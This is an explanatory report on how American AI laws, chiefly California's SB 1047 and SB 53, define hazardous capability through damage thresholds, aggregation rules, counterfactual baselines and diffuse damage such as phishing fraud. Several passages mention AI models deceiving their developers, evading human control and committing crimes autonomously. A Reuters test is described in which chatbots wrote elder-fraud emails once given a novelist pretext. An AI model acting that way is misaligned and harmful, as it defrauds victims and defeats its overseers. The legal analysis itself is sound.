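# How AI laws define hazardous capability: damage thresholds, covered harms and diffuse damage

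## What a harm-based definition does in an AI law

Several American AI laws and bills put duties on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. Most of them contain two tests. The first measures the model or its developer, usually by the amount of computation used in training. The second, the harm-based definition, describes a kind and scale of harm, such as $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer's duties concern the model's potential to bring about such harm.

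Most of the vocabulary comes from California. The legislature passed the state's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Early versions of the bill used the term "hazardous capability", and the final version used "critical harm". *California SB 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, uses "catastrophic risk". The terms differ in important ways, but each identifies the dangers the legislation covers.

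### Why laws use both compute and harm

SB 53 applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to this scope every year, and the statute tells it to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold fits these criteria well, but a harm test does badly on all three. Nobody can test a model for knowledge of weapons before it is trained, and afterwards the result depends on who does the testing and how hard they try.

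Compute measures only what went into training a model. A company that knows its model crossed 10^26 operations can't tell from that whether to test it for help with nerve agents or for incorrect tax advice. Under SB 53, a developer that meets the compute threshold and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines what these developers test for.

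The two tests are linked because compute is used as a proxy for danger. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to reset the compute threshold every year to catch models with a significant risk of causing critical harm, based partly on how much compute had gone into models already found likely to cause it. Any such proxy will cover some models it shouldn't and miss some it should cover. Many models above the threshold may pose no significant risk of critical harm, and the legislature concedes in its SB 53 findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. For a while, SB 1047 also covered models below the threshold if they could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier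 Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood in March 2024.

A government can also test models directly instead of relying on compute. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Director of the National Security Agency determines which systems are "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the Director decides based on a model's cyber capabilities and a classified benchmarking process, and that developers take part voluntarily. Testing assesses the danger more directly than measuring compute does. Unlike with a compute threshold, though, a developer cannot work out from the published order whether its model qualifies.

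### The parts of a definition

Suppose a law covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage, and criminals use a model to write ransomware that shuts down a chain of hospitals. A definition can have up to seven parts that determine whether the law covers such an attack, but few texts include all seven.

A *covered harm* is a kind of event the law lists, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The *damage threshold* is how much damage the event must cause for the definition to apply. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A cyberattack on hospitals whose only damage was $80 million in losses would be a covered harm but would fall below that threshold.

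A harm normally has to pass both tests. Under California's SB 53, the deaths or losses must arise from an incident in which the model does one of the listed things. Two published guides, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and Wharton's *SB 53*, put the billion-dollar threshold and the kinds of conduct in one list, as if any one item were enough. On that reading, a model that gave expert help with a chemical weapon would qualify however little harm could follow, and so would a billion dollars of damage from any cause.

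The *aggregation rule* determines whether separate losses can be added together. Suppose the ransomware hits forty hospitals over six weeks and costs each of them $15 million, for a total of $600 million. SB 53 counts only a "single incident", so a lawyer for the developer would argue that there were forty incidents of $15 million each. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) summarizes the June 2024 version of SB 1047 as allowing for "multiple related incidents". Under that wording, the losses could very probably be added together.

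A harm-based definition also requires a *causal link* between the model and the damage, so a criminal's use of a model during the crime is not enough. SB 53 requires that the developer's activities "materially contribute" to the harm, and SB 1047 required that the model "caused or materially enabled" it. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, was stricter. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's conduct, and that conduct had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm.

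A *counterfactual clause* compares the harm with what people could have done without the model. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". If the hospital attackers could have bought equally good ransomware on a criminal forum for a few hundred dollars, the harm would not count. The bill's baseline is a world without any covered model, so a developer could not excuse itself by showing that a rival's covered model would have given the same help.

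*Exclusions* remove what the rest of the definition would otherwise cover. SB 53, for instance, does not treat a fall in the value of shares as damage to property, so if the hospital chain's stock market value drops by $2 billion on the news, none of that loss counts toward the threshold. Some exclusions partly serve the purpose of a counterfactual clause. SB 53 has no general test of what would have happened without the model, but it excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

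Last, a *catch-all clause* covers harms that nobody thought to list, but it leaves developers uncertain about which harms count. SB 1047 ended its list with "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, a legal commentary on the bill, identified this clause as potentially the most concerning item for the companies affected. SB 53 has no catch-all clause.

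### Capability, risk and incident

AI laws attach duties to three different things, and the same words about harm mean something different in each setting.

A capability is what someone could do with a model, or what the model could do by itself. A model that can guide a novice through producing a pathogen has a dangerous capability even if it has safeguards or sits on a disconnected server. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 also counted capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model.

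Risk also depends on how likely the harm is. The same model poses a small risk if its developer guards the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and blocks the relevant questions, and a much larger risk if anyone can download it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", so a developer may argue that its safeguards have made a capable model acceptably safe. The final version of SB 1047 also provided for tests that took safeguards into account where appropriate.

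A safety incident is an event that has already happened, but it need not be a disaster. SB 1047 defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as an event, such as the theft of a model's weights, that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53 in its last days before the legislature, records that amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. It also records that the drafters had folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". Developers must still describe the capability thresholds they use, but as one step in assessing risk.

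### What a definition can trigger

A definition has no effect until the law attaches a consequence to it. The Californian texts include examples of all the main consequences.

| Consequence | Example | When someone must judge the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | SB 53: large developers publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | In advance, as a forecast |
| Incident report | SB 53: 15 days from discovery of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Within days of the event |
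| Ban on release | SB 1047: no commercial or public use if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Just before release, as a forecast |
| Stop order | SB 1047 in March 2024: a court could order a full shutdown or deletion of the model | While harm is imminent or under way |
| Liability | SB 1047: damages, and a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 percent for later violations | After the loss |

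Suppose a legislature sets the damage threshold in its definition at $1 billion and uses it for every row. This works well for the safety plan. The developer has to decide whether a scenario counts as a disaster, and its choice of tests will seldom depend on whether an attack on a power grid would cause $1.5 billion or $4 billion in damage. The high figure also keeps the plan from filling up with minor hazards. A high figure can suit a ban on release too, because a mistaken ban takes a useful product away from everyone. The Assembly committee defended SB 1047 on this ground in June 2024, describing the ban as confined to extreme cases with unreasonable risks of mass casualties or massive economic damage.

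The billion-dollar threshold is poorly suited to incident reports. These reports are meant to alert officials early, but the full cost of a large cyberattack may take months to add up, and a near miss causes no damage to count. SB 53 partly addresses this with other triggers. Loss of control of a model is reportable if it causes any death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer can be reportable without any injury if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Purely financial losses have no such lower trigger and generally become reportable only when a catastrophic risk has materialised, so the billion-dollar threshold still applies to them.

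A damage threshold creates a similar difficulty for stop orders, because a judge who waited for $1 billion in damage would act too late. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 allowed shutdown orders in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, without requiring a minimum dollar amount of damage.

Courts decide liability after the event, when they can count what people lost, and there is no obvious reason to refuse compensation because the total came to only $900 million. California's ordinary negligence rule, cited in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, makes people liable for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care and sets no minimum amount of damage. The final version of SB 1047 likewise did not apply its damage threshold to the civil penalty. The $500 million figure governed the risk assessments and the ban, while the penalty required a violation that caused death,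 bodily harm, harm to property or theft of any size, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* says the amendment behind this provision let the attorney general sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. That somewhat overstates the restriction, since the text lists injunctions as a remedy without that condition and does not limit the penalty to critical harm.

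SB 53 penalizes developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow their own frameworks. The size of any resulting damage affects only how severe the violation is. Wharton describes this as an approach taken before harm occurs. As one possible explanation, it offers a view common among AI governance specialists, that catastrophic stakes may be too high to leave to lawsuits afterwards. A high damage threshold in this type of law means that nobody has to plan for or report smaller harms under SB 53, though duties under other laws still apply.

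### Diffuse damage

There is more than one way to lose a billion dollars. An attacker might use a model to disable a regional power grid and cause $1 billion of damage in a night. Or fraudsters might use a model to write convincing personal messages, and a million people might lose $1,000 each:

1,000,000 × $1,000 = $1,000,000,000

The total damage is the same in both cases, but a definition with a $1 billion threshold and a single-incident rule covers the grid case and very probably misses the fraud. If the definition also counts "multiple related incidents", whether it covers the fraud depends on who sent the messages. A campaign run by one gang looks like a set of related incidents, but messages from ten thousand unconnected fraudsters using the same model do not, or at least not clearly.

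The fraud is a case of *diffuse damage*, a large total loss made up of many small losses spread over many victims and events. The aggregation rule is the most visible obstacle to counting it, but not the only one. The list of covered harms may leave out fraud against individuals. Someone would have to show the model's contribution across a million separate deceptions. And because people lost money to scams long before language models existed, a counterfactual clause would require an estimate of how many of these victims would have lost their money anyway. If 700,000 would have, the model accounts for an extra $300 million, and the fraud falls below the threshold of a definition that counts only the extra loss.

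### The starting point: the executive order of October 2023

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was the first American attempt to define dangerous models in general terms. It called them "dual-use foundation models", by analogy with goods that have both civilian and military uses. Such a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), broad training data and a wide range of applications. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. The definition did not set a dollar threshold for harm.

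The order gave three examples. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Or it might evade human control through deception or obfuscation. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, so the definition depended strictly on capability.

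The order's definition had several of the parts described above in some form. Its examples were covered harms, and the words "such as" before them left the list open, much as a catch-all clause does. The phrase "substantially lowering the barrier" implied a comparison with the world without the model. The threshold was "serious risk", with no dollar amount or number of deaths. The order needed no aggregation rule because there were no amounts to add up.

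This loose wording was tolerable because it had little practical effect. Companies that were developing these models, or intended to, had to give the federal government information about their training runs, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests, but the order did not forbid anyone to release a model. In practice, companies also did not have to interpret "serious risk" to know whether to report. Until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

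The order mentions diffuse damage outside its definition of a dual-use model. Its opening section names fraud among the harms of irresponsible AI use, and its principle on consumer protection warns of mistakes and misuse that could harm patients or cost consumers and small businesses money. The White House proposed to address these harms through existing consumer law and further safeguards. The definition's examples of what makes a model dual-use include none of them, although a determined reader could have argued that fraud on a large enough scale threatens national economic security.

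President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). By then, state bills had included much of its content. SB 1047, as the California Senate considered it in March 2024, used the same figure of 10^26 operations and also listed weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and crimes that a model commits autonomously. The cyberattacks and autonomous crimes had to cause at least $500 million in damage to be covered.

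## The first definition: California's SB 1047 in early 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The original bill defined a hazardous capability as a covered model's capacity to enable any of four listed harms, subject to the counterfactual clause. It also used the term "critical harm", which at this stage meant any of those four harms.

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists five rounds of Senate amendments between March 20 and May 16. The drafters reworked much of the bill in that time, but the third round's text, dated April 16, kept the February wording of the four harms. The version that the Senate passed on May 21 still depended on hazardous capability, as Digital Policy Alert recorded in *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

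*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on April 2, quoted a coalition of trade associations that objected to "hazardous capability" as a novel standard out of line with federal rules. The coalition was partly right, because the executive order of October 2023 contained no dollar thresholds, but the kinds of harm in the bill's definition were close to the order's own examples.

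### The four harms

Clause (A) applies when someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and causes mass casualties. It has no dollar threshold, so it would not cover a group that used a covered model to build a radiological bomb and contaminated a business district at a cost of $5 billion without hurting anyone. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, noticed this gap and asked Wiener to add property damage. The clause also leaves out a poisoner who kills two people with a nerve agent, though the bill sets no minimum number for "mass" casualties.

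Clause (B) covers at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which the bill defines as physical or virtual systems whose loss would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, public health or safety "in the state". The infrastructure requirement excludes ordinary cybercrime. If a gang used a model to steal $600 million from online shoppers, the damage would pass the threshold, but shoppers' accounts are not critical infrastructure. Banks are a harder case, since an attack that stops the state's main payment network probably qualifies, but using stolen passwords to take money from a bank's customers probably does not.

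The words "in the state" also narrow the clause. An attack that blacked out Texas but had little effect on California would arguably fall outside (B), whatever it cost. The damage itself, though, can apparently occur anywhere, and it need not be to the infrastructure. If a cyberattack shuts a pipeline, the text seems broad enough to include the losses of businesses that run out of fuel. But the bill does not define "damage", so it is unclear whether ransom payments or lost sales count along with repair costs.

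The $500 million in damage can come "via a single incident or multiple related incidents", so the attacks in one group's campaign can probably be added together. But the bill does not say what makes incidents related, which could be a shared attacker, a shared method or a shared model. If a shared model were enough, the word "related" would exclude almost no cyberattacks on infrastructure that used that model. The Judiciary Committee's summary of the clause omits the rule on combining incidents.

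Clause (C) covers the same amount of damage when a model causes it "autonomously", through conduct that would break California's Penal Code if a human did it. The clause refers to a human because a model cannot commit a crime under existing law. The damage does not have to involve critical infrastructure, so theft from shoppers could count if the model steals on its own. Clause (C) does not apply if the model only drafts messages for a human thief.

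The difficult cases lie between these two. Suppose a user tells a model to steal as much money as it can, and the model then picks the victims, writes the messages and moves the money without further instructions. The bill does not define "autonomously", but its definition of an AI safety incident refers to a model "autonomously engaging" in unsafe behavior "other than at the request of a user". The drafters did not include this exclusion in (C), which suggests that a model carrying out a requested crime without supervision can still be acting autonomously.

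Clause (C) has no rule on whether damage from separate incidents can be added together, and lawyers could argue either way. A developer would argue that because the drafters expressly allowed related incidents to be added together in (B) but not in (C), only a single course of conduct counts under (C). The opposite argument seems somewhat stronger. The wording in (B) also limits addition to related incidents, while (C) has no such limit and depends only on how much damage the model has done. On this reading, (C) would apply to a model that commits 500,000 separate thefts of $1,000 each, because they add up to $500 million of damage. (C) would therefore cover diffuse damage more readily than (B), though only when no human is directing the crimes.

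Clause (D) adds "other threats to public safety and security that are of comparable severity". It can cover disasters that the other clauses narrowly miss. The radiological bomb that kills nobody and the blackout in Texas are good candidates. So is a cyberattack on hospitals that kills 300 patients but causes only $50 million of damage, because (B) at the time measured only monetary damage.

How far (D) goes beyond such cases depends on what "comparable severity" means. If any $500 million loss were severe enough, the drafters would have had no reason to require critical infrastructure in (B) or autonomy in (C). Courts also usually read a general item at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. But the bill as introduced required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors a wider reading. Critics soon argued that (D) could cover phishing and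 medical errors, a dispute discussed in the next section.

### The comparison with a world without covered models

A harm on the list counts only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The baseline includes everything people can do without one, using textbooks, search engines, ordinary software and smaller AI models. The bill does not define how to measure difficulty, but time, money and expertise are the obvious measures.

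Because the bill says "*a* covered model" rather than "*the* covered model", a developer can't excuse its model by arguing that another covered model would have enabled the same harm. Suppose that a criminal group would need 24 months to break into the control systems of several power companies without any covered model. Two developers, Alder and Birch, each release a covered model that cuts the work to 3 months. The group uses Alder's model and causes $700 million of damage. Alder argues that its model made no difference because the group would otherwise have used Birch's, and Birch would have made the same argument if the group had used its model. If the bill compared the attack with a world that lacked only the model in question, both arguments would work, and neither model would have a hazardous capability. The bill instead compares the attack with a world without any covered model, so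 both models have a hazardous capability.

This baseline creates the opposite problem for harmless models. Suppose a third developer, Cedar, has a covered model that can't provide useful information about power companies but can translate documents, keep accounts and answer email. With this help, the group needs 16 months instead of 24. The attack would be significantly more difficult without access to a covered model, so on a literal reading Cedar's model has a hazardous capability too. As covered models become better at ordinary office work, more of them would have a hazardous capability under this reading.

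Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, proposed a different baseline in the spring of 2024. Under his baseline, people would still have access to covered models "known to be safe", but not to other covered models. If Cedar's model is one of the safe ones, the results for Alder's model are as follows.

| What criminals have without Alder's model | Time without it | Time with it | Does Alder's model have a hazardous capability? |
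|---|---|---|---|
| Every other model, including Birch's | 3 months | 3 months | No |
| No covered model (SB 1047) | 24 months | 3 months | Yes |
| Safe covered models only (Mowshowitz) | 16 months | 3 months | Yes |

Under the proposal, Alder and Birch still cannot escape the definition by pointing to each other's models. As Mowshowitz put it, two equally helpful models either both have a hazardous capability or both lack one. A new model that only matched Cedar's at office work would not have a hazardous capability, because it would add nothing to what safe models already provide.

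The proposal also has weaknesses. It defines hazardous models by comparison with safe ones, so somebody must first decide which models are safe, and the first covered model has no predecessor to be compared with. It could let danger build up in small steps too. Suppose a saving of six months counts as significant, and five successive models cut the time needed for an attack from 24 months to 20, 16, 12, 8 and finally 4. Each saves only four months compared with the one before, so each passes as safe and joins the baseline for the next. With the fifth model, the attack takes a sixth of the original time, but none of the five counts as having a hazardous capability. Under the bill's own wording, the second model would have counted as having one, because it saves eight months from the original 24.

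The bill's baseline also stays fixed as technology improves. For models below the compute threshold, the April text tied its performance test to what a model above the threshold could do in 2024. A small, cheap model released in 2030 with the general performance of a 2024 frontier model could therefore be a covered model, and the comparison would exclude it along with other covered models. Developers in 2030 would still have to compare their models with roughly the tools of early 2024, even if every phone had much better ones. This guards against the step-by-step problem, but it also means that a developer could be responsible for a capability that had long been common.

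The comparison narrows clause (C) much less than it narrows the others. Clause (C) covers damage done by an AI model acting on its own. Without covered models, only smaller and weaker models could cause that damage, and in 2024 none of them looked able to commit crimes causing $500 million in damage unaided. Almost any covered model that could do so would therefore pass the comparison.

### What turned on the definition

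Under the February text, a developer's duties depended on whether it could rule out a hazardous capability. Before training a new covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This determination required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. It also had to allow for a margin of safety and for later changes to the model, including the removal of its safeguards.

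This test made the definition considerably broader in practice than the list of harms alone. The $500 million threshold was no longer a strict cutoff, since a model that could enable a $400 million attack on a power grid might well "come close". Clause (D) also became harder to comply with, because a developer had to rule out threats that the legislature had not named. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained to the Judiciary Committee that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm" and many inconceivable ones.

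As a shortcut, the bill let a developer make the determination if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had one, or than a smaller model that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities. By April, the drafters had also required that the new model not have greater general capability. After the legislature dropped this mechanism, Mowshowitz praised it in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* for sparing harmless models, because a developer behind the frontier of models without hazardous capabilities had only to point that out.

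On April 16 the drafters renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and wrote that a developer "may", rather than "shall", assess whether its model qualified. This made it clearer that the exemption was optional. Two weeks earlier, the trade associations had told the Judiciary Committee that the bill created a catch-22, because a developer could not show that a model was safe without training and testing it, and could not train it without showing that it was safe. The committee answered that they had misread the bill, which required a developer to determine *whether* it could make the determination but let it train the model under safeguards if it could not. The committee expected most developers to be unable to make the determination before training.

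Before training a model, a developer without the exemption had to secure it against theft, including by well-resourced attackers, and be able to shut it down fully. The developer also had to follow guidance from federal and state bodies and write a safety protocol that described its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model, and if the results were good, it could seek the exemption again. Otherwise, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release and certify its compliance every year, with an account of the "nature and magnitude" of the model's hazardous capabilities.

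The wording of these duties did not always fit the definition. The ban on training applied if "an individual, or the covered model itself" might cause a critical harm, but the ban on release mentioned only an individual. Read literally, the ban on release did not cover the danger in clause (C), a model committing crimes on its own initiative. This looks like an oversight, since the bill's drafters plainly cared about that danger. Another duty required safeguards against people using the model to create a derivative model that then caused a critical harm. This duty did not mention hazardous capability, and the counterfactual clause was part of that term, not of "critical harm". The duty therefore apparently applied even if the harm would have been just as easy to cause without a covered model.

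Developers who claimed the exemption had to certify the basis for it under penalty of perjury. The April text treated a good-faith mistake as compliance if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until the developer met the other duties. A developer could not rely on its own determination that a model was exempt if it ignored a danger that a comparable developer or the state's new Frontier Model Division had already identified.

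### The figure of $500 million

Neither the bill nor the Judiciary Committee's analysis contains a reason for choosing $500 million. The legislature's findings at the start of the bill mention weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber weapons but no sum of money. The committee called the required level of "potential carnage" "substantial" without explaining the figure. Wiener gave the committee an argument for the bill's other main number, 10^26 operations, but no similar one for the damage threshold. He said that no one had yet used that many operations to train a model, and that tests of existing models showed warning signs about substantially larger ones.

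People who took the risks seriously disagreed about whether the figure was too high or too low. The Future of Life Institute called it "remarkably high" and asked Wiener to remove it from both (B) and (C), so that any capability to facilitate cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would count. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, called the bar for massive harm "somewhat too low", though not a terrible choice. A lower bar covers more models, so the two positions partly reflect different views about how many developers the law should burden.

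The institute's stronger objection was practical. It argued that the threshold would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. A test can show that a model finds a serious flaw in a water utility's software, but whether an attack through that flaw would cost $50 million or $5 billion depends on how many utilities run the software, how fast they repair it and who goes without water in the meantime. The developer would have to forecast the economic damage as well, and two honest developers' forecasts could easily differ by a factor of ten. Wiener kept the figure anyway. The final bill, which the legislature sent to the governor in September 2024, still has $500 million in the successors to both clauses, and clause (A) still counts only casualties.

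The bill's treatment of inflation did change. The February and April texts fixed the threshold at $500 million with no adjustment; the committee gave no reason for this, and the bill contains none. Mowshowitz considered the lack of adjustment a small flaw and suggested adding the words "in 2024 dollars". A fixed sum loses value as prices rise, so the law would gradually have covered smaller disasters without any vote to extend it. At 3 percent annual inflation, $500 million would buy after ten years what $372 million buys at the start.

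The final text, as LegiPlex reproduces it, adjusts the damage thresholds every year from January 1, 2026, using California's consumer price index and rounding to the nearest $100. At the same 3 percent annual inflation, ten adjustments would have raised the threshold to about $672 million.

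## The 2024 dispute over phishing, medical errors and other diffuse damage

In the spring of 2024, critics of SB 1047 argued that its $500 million figure would classify almost any popular model as hazardous. They worried most about clause (D), which covered unlisted threats of "comparable severity". If $500 million of damage alone met that standard, a developer would have to add up the losses from every scam and every piece of bad advice in which its model played a part. Supporters answered that the definition already excluded such losses.

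### Pope's calculation

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, put the objection into numbers. He started from the FBI's count of cybercrime losses in 2023, about $12.5 billion. He supposed that losses would stay near that level, and that about 5 percent of cybercriminals would use whichever open model (one whose weights anyone can download) was the most capable at the time. If those criminals do an average amount of damage, the result is:

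$12.5 billion × 5% = $625 million

This is more than $500 million. Pope concluded that criminals would predictably use any new leading open model in attacks that passed the threshold, and that the bill would therefore ban it "even if that model wouldn't increase the damage caused by those attacks at all".

The calculation applies to any leading open model, whatever its abilities. When a better one comes out, the same criminals switch to it, and the $625 million is then attributed to the new model, while total losses stay at $12.5 billion.

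SB 1047 allowed the release of a hazardous model with reasonable safeguards, so Pope's word "ban" needs some qualification. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for fraudsters and cut them off, but a developer that publishes the weights can't, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. So if the definition covered scattered fraud, it could well have worked as a ban on leading open models. Mowshowitz, who defended the bill, wrote that if cumulative losses counted, this would be a problem for all models, open or closed.

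Pope also argued, without relying on crime figures, that the side effects of open models would predictably exceed $500 million if the models ever became useful to a significant number of people. That sum is a large loss for one disaster but, in Pope's words, "absolute peanuts" next to the whole economy. If 100 million people use a model and each suffers an average of $5 of harm a year, the total is $500 million, even if the model also saves each of them $500.

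### Objections about general-purpose tools

Other critics asked what counts as using a model for a crime. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, raised the question in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, a message published on the blog Marginal Revolution. He asked whether it would count if he used GPT-4 to write a phishing email against a city's wastewater treatment plant, and answered, "Quite possibly so". He doubted that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had first had to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would commit serious crimes with their computers.

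Ball's email targets a treatment plant, which is critical infrastructure, so the example falls under clause (B) and is not a case of diffuse damage. Under the bill's wording, one email almost certainly doesn't enable the attack. The attack would have to cause at least $500 million of damage (Ball's figure of "tens of millions" for autonomous crimes understates the threshold) and be significantly more difficult without a covered model, but anyone can write a plausible email to a plant operator without one.

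The example becomes harder if the model does more of the work, such as researching every employee, writing to each of them and answering their replies. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, discussed a similar case in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, in which a model writes a phishing email, an employee gives away a password, and the attacker uses it to blow up a power plant. Alexander agreed that the law should be clearer about this, but said no law will ever be as exact as computer code.

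Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, opposed regulating general-purpose models by their worst uses. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), he compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be of much use, and people would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. He wanted legislators to regulate applications instead. He considered it practically impossible for a model's builder to ensure that nobody uses it to cause $500 million of damage, because users can trick closed models into giving harmful answers and can retrain open ones.

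Ng credited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the idea that safety is a property of applications. Their AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, uses phishing as an example. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails aimed at a particular person. But they pointed out that such messages are "just regular emails". The harm usually comes from a link or an attached file, which a criminal can add afterwards without showing it to the model.

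Journalists have since run into the same difficulty while reporting *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, a Reuters special report. They asked several leading chatbots to write emails to defraud elderly people. The chatbots mostly refused when the request made the purpose clear. They complied after mild persuasion or a simple pretext, such as a novelist needing the emails for a book, so refusals of this kind stop only criminals who admit what they are doing.

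These arguments are strong for phishing but much weaker for weapons. Working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous whatever reason a user gives for wanting them, so a developer can reasonably test a model for that knowledge and remove it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes roughly this position, arguing that some safety measures make sense for the model itself and others for the product or the setting in which people use it.

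Ng also overstated what the bill required, since developers had to take reasonable precautions but did not have to guarantee the result. But his motor comparison illustrates why the counterfactual clause could have covered models that were only good at office work. A guided bomb would be significantly more difficult to build without electric motors. If a law applied SB 1047's wording to motors, every motor that could go into a bomb, including a blender's, would therefore have a hazardous capability.

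### Mowshowitz's reading of "comparable severity"

Mowshowitz replied to Pope that $500 million of damage could not by itself satisfy (D), because (B) and (C) each require something besides that sum. In his view, an unlisted harm had to be as acute and severe as the listed ones, or a good deal larger. He suggested a very large riot as an example.

On this reading, Pope's $625 million falls outside (D) because it meets only the dollar threshold. The crime figures support Mowshowitz, since most of the $12.5 billion did not come from anything like an attack on infrastructure. According to the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report*, investment fraud accounted for $4.57 billion and business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a business email account and divert payments, for another $2.9 billion. Ransomware, the category closest to clause (B), accounted for $59.6 million, and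 fewer than half of the ransomware complaints came from organizations in critical infrastructure. The FBI's ransomware figures normally leave out lost business and repairs, so the real cost was higher, but fraud still makes up far more of the total.

But Mowshowitz accepted that many small incidents, such as medical errors or malware emails, could add up to something of comparable severity. He thought it highly reasonable to require that they cause "at least billions of dollars of counterfactual harm". That threshold is several times larger than the sum in Pope's calculation and, unlike Pope's, includes only damage that would not have happened without the model.

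Elsewhere in the same discussion, Mowshowitz wrote that the definition "very clearly" did not apply to $500 million of scattered medical errors or phishing. The two statements are consistent, because $500 million is not billions, but together they leave a developer having to forecast whether its model might add billions in scattered losses, when the bill gives no figure at which these begin to count. His shorter article for general readers, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, omits the concession about billions and lists phishing attacks and scams among the things that the definition did not cover.

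He probably had the better reading of the text. He also granted that critics could reasonably worry that officials and courts would read it differently. A developer has to decide whether to release a model long before any court rules.

### Total damage and added damage

Pope and Mowshowitz were measuring different things. Pope's $625 million is all the damage done by criminals who use the model. Mowshowitz's counterfactual harm is the part that the model adds. The two are related as follows:

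added damage = total losses × share of criminals using the model × uplift

The share is the part of total losses that those criminals cause, as in Pope's calculation. *Uplift* here means the fraction of their damage that would not have happened without the model. If a gang steals $10 million with the model and would have stolen $8 million without it, the uplift is 20 percent.

At Pope's 5 percent share and an uplift of 20 percent, the model adds $125 million in damage, a quarter of the threshold. For it to add $500 million when total losses are $12.5 billion, share times uplift must reach 4 percent, which at a 5 percent share means an uplift of 80 percent. If Pope had counted only added damage, his conclusion would therefore have required the model's users to steal five times as much as they would have without it.

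The requirement becomes easier to meet as cybercrime grows. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists reported losses of $16.6 billion for 2024 and $20.877 billion for 2025, a 26 percent increase that Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) also notes.

| Annual losses | Share × uplift needed to add $500 million | Uplift needed at a 5% share | How many times more the users must steal |
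|---|---|---|---|
| $12.5 billion (reported, 2023) | 4.0% | 80% | 5.0 |
| $16.6 billion (reported, 2024) | 3.0% | 60% | 2.5 |
| $20.877 billion (reported, 2025) | 2.4% | 48% | 1.9 |
| $148.2 billion (estimated, 2025) | 0.34% | 6.7% | 1.07 |

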